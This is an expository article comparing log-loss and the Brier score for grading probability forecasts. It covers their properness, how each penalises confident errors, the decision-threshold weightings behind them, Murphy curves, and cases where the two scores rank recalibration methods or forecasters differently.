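# Log-loss and the Brier score: how the choice of metric changes which calibration method looks best

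## Predicted probabilities, calibration and the two scores

Log-loss and the Brier score grade predictions stated as probabilities, such as a forecaster's 70% chance of rain or a hospital model's 12% risk that a patient will be readmitted. Once the outcome is known, each score turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Brier (1950), at the U.S. Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit log-loss to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) suggested a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately.

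Both scores are best, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probability, but they can rank recalibration methods, which correct the probabilities of a finished model, differently. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested nineteen such methods on 832 sets of yes/no predictions from eight kinds of model and 104 datasets. By average improvement in Brier score, centred isotonic regression (a rising, piecewise-linear curve from predicted probability to observed frequency) came fifth and CDF-spline (a smooth curve built from cumulative distributions) came seventh. By log-loss, CDF-spline came first and centred isotonic regression came nineteenth out of twenty, with the uncorrected predictions included in the ranking.

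CDF-spline and centred isotonic regression tied on the Brier score, which both improved by an average of 0.0030 at the printed precision. They differed greatly on log-loss, where CDF-spline lowered the average by 0.018 and centred isotonic regression raised it by 0.162. The intervals around all these averages are wide and include zero, because results varied a great deal from dataset to dataset. Still, centred isotonic regression looks like a modest improvement on the average Brier score but worse than leaving the predictions alone on average log-loss.

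### Scoring a forecast by hand

Write p for the predicted probability that an event happens, and y for the outcome: 1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't. For a single prediction,

Brier score = (p − y)²

log-loss = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The log-loss of a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a set of predictions, it is the average over cases. Lower is better for both log-loss and the Brier score, and only a forecaster who is certain and right every time gets zero.

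| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | happens | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 70% | happens | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| 60% | does not happen | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 20% | does not happen | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 10% | happens | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| Average | | 0.262 | 0.781 |

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log-loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), no matter what happens. The five forecasts above did slightly worse on both scores, entirely because of the last row. The first four average 0.125 and 0.400.

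Always predicting 50% is an easy baseline to beat, though, when the event is rare or very common. A harder baseline is to always predict the base rate b, the overall fraction of cases in which the event happens. Its Brier score is b(1 − b) and its log-loss is −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b). With a base rate of 10%, these are 0.09 and 0.325. On such data, a model with a Brier score of 0.12 has less than half the 50% forecast's score of 0.25, but it is still worse than always predicting 10%.

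Even a perfect model does not score zero. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predicted each with exactly its true probability. The median Brier score was 0.167. (The same set-up gives an expected log-loss of 0.5.) These scores come from the randomness of the events, which varies with the cases, so a raw score means little when compared with a score from other data. Two methods can still be compared on the same cases, which is the only comparison needed to choose between recalibration methods.

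Papers report the Brier score on two different scales. Brier summed the squared error over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his original scale runs from 0 to 2. Halving the score gives a scale from 0 to 1. The ten rain forecasts in his 1950 paper score 0.19 on the original scale and 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) keep the original scale in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, but note that the halved score is now commonly called the Brier score too. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees, also uses the original scale. This section and those that follow use the 0-to-1 scale.

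Log-loss values depend on the base of the logarithm, so the base needs checking. Base 2 gives an answer in bits, and always saying 50% then scores exactly 1. Multiplying by 0.693 converts bits to natural logarithms. Log-loss is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and some authors flip its sign. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to be maximised, whereas most of the more recent literature minimises them, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). None of this changes which of two methods scores better, as long as both are scored under the same convention and the reader knows whether higher or lower is better.

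### Why the true probability is the best report

Brier worried that weather forecasters who knew the grading scheme could score better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by writing down what they thought. A score is *strictly proper* if its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probability, which removes the incentive to hedge.

Checking this for the two scores takes a line of calculus each. Suppose the event really has probability q and the forecaster says p. With probability q the Brier score will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p². The expected score is

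q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

The derivative of the expected Brier score with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected score therefore has a single minimum at p = q, where it equals q(1 − q). Reporting any other p raises the expected score by (p − q)².

For log-loss the expected value is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

with derivative −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). Over a common denominator this becomes

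(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on p − q, and again the unique minimum is at p = q. (If q is itself 0 or 1 the minimum sits at the end of the range, and the conclusion is the same.)

The absolute error, |p − y|, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) use as a contrast, looks reasonable but fails the test. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and the derivative with respect to p is 1 − 2q, which doesn't depend on p. If the event has a 70% chance, raising p lowers the expected error all the way up to p = 1. Reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. A recalibration method tuned to absolute error would push probabilities to 0 or 1.

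The true probability is the best forecast under both scores. However, recalibrated predictions are estimates that practically never equal it, and propriety doesn't determine how a score ranks two wrong forecasts. The derivatives of the two scores with respect to the forecast p have the same numerator, but the log-loss derivative is divided by p(1 − p). This denominator shrinks towards zero as p nears 0 or 1, so log-loss is steeper there.

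Hoessly gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 10%, and one model predicts 0% while another predicts 25%. By the formula above, the expected Brier score is 0.100 for the 0% forecast and 0.1125 for the 25% forecast. The 0% forecast scores better because it is ten percentage points from the true probability instead of fifteen. Hoessly remarks that people might well prefer the 25% forecast. Log-loss also ranks it higher, with an expected loss of 0.398. The expected log-loss of the 0% forecast is infinite because the event has a 10% chance of happening, and the loss is infinite when it does.

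The two scores can disagree even when both log-losses are finite. If the first model says 1% instead, its expected Brier score is 0.098, still better than the other model's 0.1125, but its expected log-loss is 0.470, still worse than 0.398. Both scores are strictly proper, and because these are expected values, the disagreement isn't due to noise or a small sample. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to the forecast-evaluation package scoringrules, warns that the ordering of forecasters will generally depend on the score.

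### Calibration, refinement and recalibration

Predictions are *calibrated* if they agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% should happen. Calibration in this sense is a property of a group of forecasts, not a single one. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce an early check from 1920, in which Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them lay between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%, so those forecasts look a little low.

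Calibration alone is easy to achieve. It rained in three of Brier's ten cases, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but useless to anyone deciding which day to carry an umbrella. That constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.21, more than double the 0.095 of the actual forecasts, which scored better because they gave higher chances of rain on some days than on others. In the 2005 revision of their report, Gneiting and Raftery describe such base-rate forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that the probabilities are seldom near 0 or 1.

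The constant forecaster's loss is all *refinement error*, the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration because the predictions do not fully separate the events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who says 60% before every event that happens and 40% before every event that doesn't has only calibration error. The Brier score is 0.16 and the log-loss is 0.511, but the predictions separate the two groups completely, so recalibrating 60% to 100% and 40% to 0% would reduce both losses to zero.

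Both scores combine the two kinds of error in one number, so a good score doesn't show that the predictions are well calibrated. (The formulas that separate the errors come later, with the method for running a comparison.) In another of Hoessly's simulations, built on survey data in which 7% of people had osteoporosis, predictions ten percentage points above each person's true risk had a median Brier score of 0.064. That is much better than the 0.25 of the 50% forecaster, but about the same as a forecaster would get by predicting 7% for everybody.

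*Recalibration*, or post-hoc calibration, corrects only the calibration part. It leaves the model unchanged and passes its probabilities through a function that replaces each value with a better one. If events given 90% happen 75% of the time, the function maps 0.90 to 0.75. Recalibration needs only the probabilities, so it works equally well on a person's forecasts or on a system whose internals are hidden. But it can't distinguish between two cases to which the model gave the same probability, so it can fully correct the timid forecaster but can't help the constant one.

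The function has to be learned from cases with known outcomes, which should not be the model's training cases. A model usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its probabilities look better on the training cases, and a function learned from them would correct too little. The usual practice is therefore to hold back some labelled cases from training, called a *calibration set*, and fit the function on those.

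Checking whether the correction worked requires a third set of cases, the test set. Suppose the calibration set has 500 cases and the model gave each a different probability. A sufficiently flexible function could map each of those probabilities to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It would score a perfect zero on both log-loss and Brier on the calibration set, but it would be useless on new cases. Less extreme functions can also overfit the calibration set, to a lesser degree, and this shows up only when they are scored on new cases.

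It rained on eight of the fifteen occasions when Hallenbeck forecast a probability of roughly 45%. That is 53%, but the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. A function that moved every 45% to 53% on this evidence might be fitting noise. Calibration sets are typically small, as Berta and colleagues note, so methods restrict the functions they will consider, either to a formula with a few adjustable numbers or to a broader family with a constraint on shape, such as that the function never decreases.

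## How each score charges for a wrong probability

Suppose a forecaster calls an event likely and it doesn't happen. The loss depends on how confident the forecast was.

| Forecast for an event that does not happen | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

In the middle rows, the probability left for the outcome that occurred shrinks from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. Each further factor of ten adds ln 10, or 2.30, to log-loss, no matter how many came before it. The Brier score squares a number that is already close to 1, so there is little room left for it to rise. Going from 90% to 99% adds 0.17, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.018, and all the confidence beyond that adds 0.002. (What to do about the infinite loss is a matter for "Handling predictions of exactly 0 or 1".)

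The ceiling on the Brier score also limits how much one case can change the average. In a test set of 1,000 cases, a single failed forecast adds at most 0.001 to the average Brier score, but a failed forecast of 99.9999% adds 0.0138 to the average log-loss. For comparison, in the benchmark of Berta and colleagues, the best method by log-loss lowered the average log-loss by 0.018.

When the event happens, a forecast of 99.9% instead of 99% lowers log-loss by 0.0090 and the Brier score by 0.0001. When it doesn't happen, the higher forecast raises both scores by more than that. Moving to 99.9% therefore improves the average Brier score only if fewer than about one event in 182 fails to happen, and the average log-loss only if fewer than about one in 255 does.

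### The expected cost of an error

If an event has true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by (p − q)², as the previous section showed. Subtracting the minimum from the expected log-loss in the same way gives

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

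For small errors a simpler formula is close enough. The slope of the expected log-loss, (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) from the previous section, changes at a rate of 1/(q(1 − q)) around p = q. Half that rate times the squared error gives

(p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)).

For the Brier score the slope changes at a constant rate of 2, and the same recipe returns (p − q)² exactly. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses these rates of change to compare scores: the Brier score penalises a given small error equally everywhere, while the log score penalises it more towards the ends of the range. (The factor 1/(q(1 − q)) turns up again as a weight on decision thresholds, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains, and the next section takes up that reading.)

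The table shows the expected extra loss for three errors of 0.9 percentage points.

| True probability | Forecast | Extra Brier score | Extra log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.1% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |

The Brier score gives the same expected penalty to any error of 0.9 percentage points. Log-loss penalizes a forecast of 0.1% for a 1% risk about 87 times as heavily as an equal error near 50%, and more than five times as heavily as a forecast of 1.9% for the same risk. The small-error formula gives 0.0041 for both forecasts of the 1% risk, because an error of 0.9 points is too large relative to a 1% probability for the formula to be accurate.

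Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that the extra log-loss is always at least (p − q)², which is the extra Brier score. If a forecaster's expected log-loss is within 0.001 of the best possible, the expected Brier score must therefore be within 0.001 of its own best. A small extra Brier score doesn't guarantee a small extra log-loss. For example, a forecast of 0% for a 1% risk has an extra Brier score of only 0.0001 but an infinite extra log-loss. Painsky and Wornell conclude that log-loss is a good choice to minimise when nobody knows yet which measure will matter. That seems right for training a model, but the bound doesn't determine which of two forecasters has the better Brier score.

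### How the rankings come apart

Suppose two forecasters predict a set of events, 95% of which happen. Neither can tell the events apart, so one gives every event a probability of 99% and the other gives every event 88%.

| | Brier, says 99% | Brier, says 88% | Log-loss, says 99% | Log-loss, says 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (95 in 100) | 0.0001 | 0.0144 | 0.010 | 0.128 |
| Event does not happen (5 in 100) | 0.9801 | 0.7744 | 4.605 | 2.120 |
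| Average | 0.0491 | 0.0524 | 0.2398 | 0.2275 |

The 99% forecaster has the better Brier score and the 88% forecaster has the better log-loss.

On any single yes/no event, though, the two scores agree on which forecast is better. A forecast of 99% beats one of 88% on both scores if the event happens and loses on both if it doesn't. If r is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, the Brier score is (1 − r)² and log-loss is −ln r. Both fall as r rises, so the forecaster who gave that outcome the higher probability does better on both. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, also observes that all three of the scores in his title rank forecasters identically on a given question with two possible answers.

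The two scores can rank the forecasters differently because they weight failures and successes in different ratios. Each failure raises the 99% forecaster's Brier score by 0.206 more than the 88% forecaster's, and each success raises it by 0.0143 less, so it takes about 14.4 successes to offset one failure. For log-loss, the differences are 2.485 and 0.118, so it takes about 21.1. Events that happen 95% of the time give 19 successes per failure, which is enough for the 99% forecaster to have the better Brier score but not the better log-loss. The rankings differ when the event rate is between 93.5% and about 95.5%, and match otherwise.

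Machete (2011) showed in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, their expected Brier scores are equal, but the forecast nearer to 50% has the lower expected log-loss (unless the true probability is exactly 50%, when they tie). With a true probability of 95%, for example, forecasts of 99% and 91% both have an expected Brier score of 0.0491, but their expected log-losses are 0.240 and 0.210. A cautious forecast can therefore miss by somewhat more than an overconfident one and lose on the Brier score, yet still win on log-loss. Machete proves this for cautious errors smaller than the probability of the less likely outcome, which here is five points. The 88% forecast misses by seven points, so his proof doesn't cover it, but calculating the scores gives the same result. Against a forecast of 99%, any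 forecast between about 86.3% and 91% loses on the Brier score and wins on log-loss.

When two forecasts are both above or both below the true probability, log-loss and the Brier score both rank the closer one higher. If the true probability is above 88%, for example, a forecast of 88% beats one of 80% on either score, so log-loss doesn't reward vagueness. If every case has the same true probability, the scores can rank two forecasts differently only when the forecasts are on opposite sides of it.

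The two scores can also disagree when the cases are mixed. This is probably the more important disagreement for recalibration, because a recalibration function can be accurate in one part of the range and poor in another. Suppose half the cases have a true probability of 1% and half have 50%. One function returns 0.1% and 50%, so it is wrong only about the rare events. Another returns 1% and 47%, so it is wrong only about the 50% cases. The expected extra Brier score is 0.00004 for the first function and 0.00045 for the second. The expected extra log-losses are 0.0070 and 0.0009, which reverses the order. Someone who looks only at the Brier score would therefore choose the first function, which understates a 1% risk tenfold.

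Reversals also occur in real forecasts, though the gaps can be small. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language model GPT-OSS-120B to predict news events, each with a different score as the reward. On 965 questions not used in training, the version trained on the Brier score had the better Brier score (0.1648 against 0.1653), and the version trained on the log score had the better log-loss (0.5132 against 0.5185). The Brier-trained version was also better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't, while the log-trained version had the lower expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. These figures come from one training run per score, and Turtel and colleagues found that small differences in overall performance changed with the random seed.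 They also kept all probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limited the log-loss of any forecast to 6.9 and ruled out the extreme mistakes on which the two scores differ most.

### Should errors in opposite directions cost the same?

Log-loss and the Brier score can disagree even though both are strictly proper. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten argued that log-loss is the wrong measure. He set out four axioms that only the Brier score satisfies, and log-loss fails just one of them, which he called neutrality. Suppose that one of two theories is right, but nobody knows which. Neutrality requires the wrong theory to have the same expected extra loss whichever of the two is wrong.

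Suppose one theory puts a risk at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and one of them is right. The wrong theory's expected Brier score is 0.0081 higher than the right theory's, whichever is right. Its expected log-loss is 0.144 higher if the true risk is 10%, but only 0.071 higher if the true risk is 1%. Selten thought this asymmetry was unfair to one of the theories.

For yes/no events, though, accepting the neutrality axiom means choosing the Brier score. Bickel notes that the statistician L. J. Savage showed in 1971 that the Brier score is the only strictly proper score with a symmetric loss when there are two outcomes. Anyone who thinks it worse to call a 10% risk 1% than to call a 1% risk 10% therefore has a reason to reject the axiom. Machete, for example, recommends the log score for drought forecasts, because water companies may be too lax about water use and run short if forecasters understate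 the chance of a drought.

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, attacks neutrality with an example that avoids tiny probabilities. One person gives 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4. Another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true probability is 1/2. Under neutrality, they are equally far from the truth. If each also states the correct probability for the other's event, and is scored on the four possible combinations of the two events, their expected Brier scores are 0.375 and 0.383. (Here and below, the Brier score for more than two outcomes is half the sum of the squared errors.) Each person has added only a correct belief, yet their expected Brier scores now differ. Each person's extra log-loss is unchanged.

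The underlying property is that log-losses add up. MacKay points out that only the log score gives the same result whether one scores independent events separately or together. In another example from McCutcheon, this choice changes which forecaster gets the lower, and therefore better, Brier score. One forecaster gives a 1/2 chance of rain in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, another gives 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. Scored city by city, their Brier scores total 0.5 and 0.484, so the second forecaster wins. Scored on the four combinations of weather, their Brier scores are 0.375 and 0.422, so the first forecaster wins. Log-loss favours the second forecaster both ways.

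These examples count against the Brier score as a general measure of accuracy. They depend on the choice between scoring cases separately and scoring them jointly, so they matter much less for comparing recalibration methods on yes/no outcomes, where everybody scores each case separately and averages the results.

### Is log-loss too sensitive near zero?

Selten's other complaint, which applies directly to yes/no predictions, is that the expected extra log-loss from predicting one probability when another is true can be arbitrarily large, however close the two are. He thought there was usually no good theoretical reason to predict 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet that choice could decide which of two theories scored better.

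McCutcheon replies that the penalty for understating the probability of a rare event applies only when the event happens. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the forecast is 10⁻¹⁰, the expected extra log-loss is only about 0.0001. Even with a forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰, it is about 0.001.

The arithmetic is correct for expected values, but a real test set is a single random sample. In 1,000 cases of this sort, the event has about a 1% chance of occurring. If it does, the forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ adds 0.023 to the average log-loss, and the forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰ adds 0.115. The comparison will therefore usually not reveal the mistake, though occasionally the mistake will determine the result. Selten's worry about two theories is reasonable for a test set of that size.

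McCutcheon's reply also assumes that the event really is very rare. A recalibration function may return 10⁻¹⁰ for cases whose true rate is 1%, because it had too few examples in that part of the range. This error adds 0.17 to the expected log-loss but only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Whether log-loss is too harsh here depends on whether anybody would act differently on a risk of 1% than on a risk of one in ten billion, as an insurer would. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score for people who care about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

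Errors in the recorded outcomes are a better argument for Selten's side. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that datasets of forecasting questions probably contain some wrong or ambiguous resolutions, and shows that a forecaster can then get a better log score by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by reporting the true ones. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and 1% of all outcomes are recorded wrongly. The event will then appear in the data about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% will have an expected log-loss 0.016 higher than one who says 1.1%. Their expected Brier score will also be worse, but only by 0.0001. A large log-loss from a few confident failures is therefore a reason to check how those outcomes were recorded before blaming the method.

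### Should only the probability of what happened count?

Supporters of log-loss often appeal to *locality*, the principle that a score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, log-loss is essentially the only proper score with this property. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) credits this result to Bernardo (1979).

In McCutcheon's illustration of the principle, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives 70% to heads, 10% to tails followed by a six, and 20% to tails followed by any other number. Beatrice gives 70%, 15% and 15%. The coin lands heads. Their log-losses are the same because both gave heads 70%, but Amy's Brier score is 0.070 and Beatrice's is 0.0675. Amy does worse only because of how she split the remaining 30% between results of a die that nobody rolled.

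A forecaster can also give the right answer a higher probability than another forecaster does and get a worse Brier score. In MacKay's example of a football match between Brazil and Ghana, one forecaster gives 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The first forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20, because the second put all the remaining probability on a single wrong result.

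Bickel checked how often the choice of score affects rankings, using exams from a decision analysis course at Stanford University. Over five years, 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions, and the course graded them by the log score. Ranking the students by the quadratic score (the Brier score with its sign and scale changed) gives nearly the same order for whole exams, with a rank correlation of 0.991, but the order changes more on single questions. On average across the questions, a tenth of the students would have fallen in rank by about 5% of the class or more under the quadratic score, and on one question a tenth would have fallen by at least 21%. Students would probably object to scoring below someone who gave the right answer a lower probability, and Bickel recommends the log score wherever rank matters.

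That is a good argument for grading multiple-choice exams by log-loss, but it doesn't apply to yes/no outcomes. A forecaster who gives 70% to yes must give 30% to no, so there is no choice about how to distribute the remaining probability. The Brier score then depends only on the probability given to what happened, as log-loss does. MacKay says that the problem disappears with two outcomes, McCutcheon notes that his own theorem has no two-outcome version, and in Bickel's simulations of single questions the rank correlation with two answers is exactly 1. The reversal between the forecasters who say 99% and 88% comes from the relative size of wins and losses, not from locality.

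Bickel also considers people whose reward depends on their score. Someone who dislikes risk will report a probability that differs from their real belief to avoid a very bad result, and in most of his calculations this difference is smallest under the log score. Machete objects that this finding depends on a particular assumption about how people value their scores. The argument is relevant to paying human forecasters, but not to fitting a function to a calibration set, because the function receives no reward.

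One argument for log-loss still holds with two outcomes: it is tied to likelihood, the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Adding up log-losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities the forecaster gave to each outcome. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues on similar grounds that any evaluation should include the log score, because a difference in log score translates into how much more probability one forecaster gave to what happened. His examples are about continuous quantities, but this point also applies to two outcomes. If 95 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who always says 88% gives the sequence 3.4 times as much probability as one who always says 99%. In 1,000 events at the same rate, the ratio is about 230,000.

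Selten knew of this connection and still didn't recommend the log score. The likelihood ratio, large as it is, compares a true rate of 88% with a true rate of 99%, and the true rate is 95%. With enough data, the likelihood will favor whichever forecast has the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, even when the other is closer in percentage points. Someone who wants the smaller error in percentage points can accept all these calculations and still use the Brier score.

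## Choosing the score before seeing the results

Strictly proper scores give forecasters a reason to be honest, but they constrain the person choosing the score much less, as Merkle and Steyvers point out in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (2013). Someone who computes both log-loss and the Brier score for several recalibration methods, and then decides which score matters, is partly choosing the winner. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that questionable practices in comparative studies can make any method look superior. Choosing the score in advance requires a reason that doesn't depend on the results, and the most useful one is how people will act on the probabilities.

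### From decisions to scores

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may develop a disease. Treatment costs c and prevents the disease, which would otherwise cost 1. Compared with perfect foresight, treating a patient who would have stayed healthy costs an extra c. Not treating a patient who falls ill costs an extra 1 − c, because the disease costs 1 and treatment would have cost c.

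If the probability of illness is p, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − p) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)p. Treating has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above c, so c is both the loss from a false alarm and the threshold for acting. A doctor with a threshold of 10% regards a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Now imagine many users with different thresholds who all rely on the same forecast p, and suppose the event does not happen. Users with thresholds below p act and pay c each, and the rest pay nothing. If every threshold between 0 and 1 gets a weight of 2, the total cost is

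∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p²,

which is the Brier score for outcome 0. If the event does happen, the users with thresholds above p fail to act and pay 1 − c each. The total is then ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)², which is the Brier score for outcome 1.

With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead, the total for outcome 0 is

∫₀ᵖ c/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p),

and for outcome 1 it is ∫ₚ¹ 1/c dc = −ln p. These are the two halves of log-loss.

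*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the integrals to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and the idea that they represent a range of decision problems to Schervish (1989). The constant in front of the integral varies between papers. Merkle and Steyvers give the Brier score a weight of 1, which halves the score, and Flores and colleagues include the 2 in their proof but omit it from their theorem. The choice of constant doesn't change the rankings.

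The two scores distribute their weight very differently:

| Users' thresholds | Total weight, Brier score | Total weight, log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 10% to 90% | 1.6 | 4.39 |

The weights are symmetric around 50%, so thresholds between 90% and 99% get the same weight as those between 1% and 10%. Users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1% count for about a ninetieth as much as those between 10% and 90% under the Brier score, but more than half as much under log-loss. Each further factor of ten towards zero adds about 2.3 to the total log-loss weight, without limit. A forecast of 0 for an event that happens misleads all of those users, so its log-loss is infinite.

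A forecast error matters only to users whose decision thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability, because everyone else would make the same decision anyway. If a 1% risk is forecast as 0.1%, someone who would act on a risk of 0.5% will wrongly do nothing. If no user has a threshold between 0.1% and 1%, the error is harmless, and the Brier score's very small penalty for it is appropriate.

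This link extends to other proper scores. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a paper on weather-dependent decisions, notes that every proper score corresponds to some cost structure, so choosing a score implicitly assumes its costs suit the task. The version above also assumes a miss is equally bad for every user and only the cost of acting varies. If users differ mainly in how much a miss would hurt them, weighting thresholds equally isn't the natural starting point.

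### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve plots the average loss over the test cases for a user with threshold c against c, before any weighting of the thresholds. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposed these plots. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) doubles the loss so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score. The height at 50% is then the misclassification rate, the fraction of cases in which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Dividing the doubled height at each threshold by 2c(1 − c) gives a curve whose area is the log-loss.

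If one method's curve is below another's at every threshold, that method is better on every proper score. If the curves cross, some users are better off with one method and some with the other, and the ranking depends on how the score weights the thresholds. Log-loss and the Brier score can disagree only if the curves cross, and even then they may agree.

The two forecasters from the previous section, who said 99% and 88% about events that happened 95% of the time, are a simple example. Their curves coincide at thresholds below 88%, where everyone acts on either forecast, and above 99%, where nobody does. At thresholds between 88% and 95%, it is right to act, so users do better with the 99% forecaster. Between 95% and 99%, it is right not to act, so they do better with the 88% forecaster. The 99% forecaster gets the better Brier score because the first range is wider. Log-loss favors the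 88% forecaster because it puts more weight on the second range, which is closer to 100%.

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of solar flares one day ahead, made in 2016 and 2017, and found that the Brier score and log-loss ranked two of the systems differently. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.184, better than the 0.193 of a system from Trinity College Dublin. The Dublin system had a log-loss of 0.587, while the Korean system's was infinite because at least one of its forecasts of 0% or 100% was wrong. The infinite score makes the comparison look more one-sided than it was. The Dublin system had the lower loss for decision thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean system had the lower loss for thresholds above 50%. An operator who takes precautions at a 10% risk of a flare should therefore use the Dublin forecasts, and one who waits for 60% should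 use the Korean ones. Forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat both on either score.

Recalibrated predictions are all somewhat wrong, so we should expect their curves to cross. In a simulation from *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the curve of a system that made ideal use of its information was never above any competitor's. But the ranking of the flawed systems depended on the threshold. At thresholds around 20%, a system with random noise added to its probabilities did better than two with systematic distortions.

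### How far rankings of forecasters moved

Merkle and Steyvers tested how much the choice matters with forecasts of world events from a public website. They found ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions and ranked them under a family of scores with the threshold weight

c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α and β both to 0 gives log-loss, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. Unequal values give more weight to thresholds at one end of the range, the low end when β is larger than α.

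The rankings by Brier score and by log-loss had a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One forecaster ranked third by Brier score and last by log-loss, and four others moved by four places. With α = 9 and β = 3, which emphasises high thresholds, the forecaster ranked sixth by Brier score came first.

The person who fell from third to last tended to give extreme probabilities, some of which were wrong. Merkle and Steyvers couldn't publish the real forecasts, but they printed an artificial set with similar properties, in which they replaced 0% with 0.01% and 100% with 99.99%. One wrong forecast at either limit has a log-loss of 9.2, which adds 0.44 to an average over 21 questions. That is more than the gap between first and sixth place in the real log-loss ranking.

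The artificial forecasts reproduce both real rankings, so anyone can use them to check how much the results depend on those limits. Moving the limits to 1% and 99% lifts the last-placed forecaster to fifth by log-loss and raises the correlation between the log-loss and Brier rankings from 0.15 to about 0.83. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from a few confident mistakes and a coding decision about how heavily each should be penalized.

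A larger comparison in the same paper had a different result. Merkle and Steyvers compared each of 624 people who had answered at least eight questions with the average forecast on the questions that person had chosen. The average beat 519 of them (83%) on the Brier score and just over 80% on log-loss. Under a score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which concentrates on low thresholds, it beat only 333 (53%). The "yes" outcomes in these data were changes from the status quo, and the average forecast missed them more often. Log-loss and the Brier score therefore gave nearly the same result, but a score that treated the two ends of the range differently gave another.

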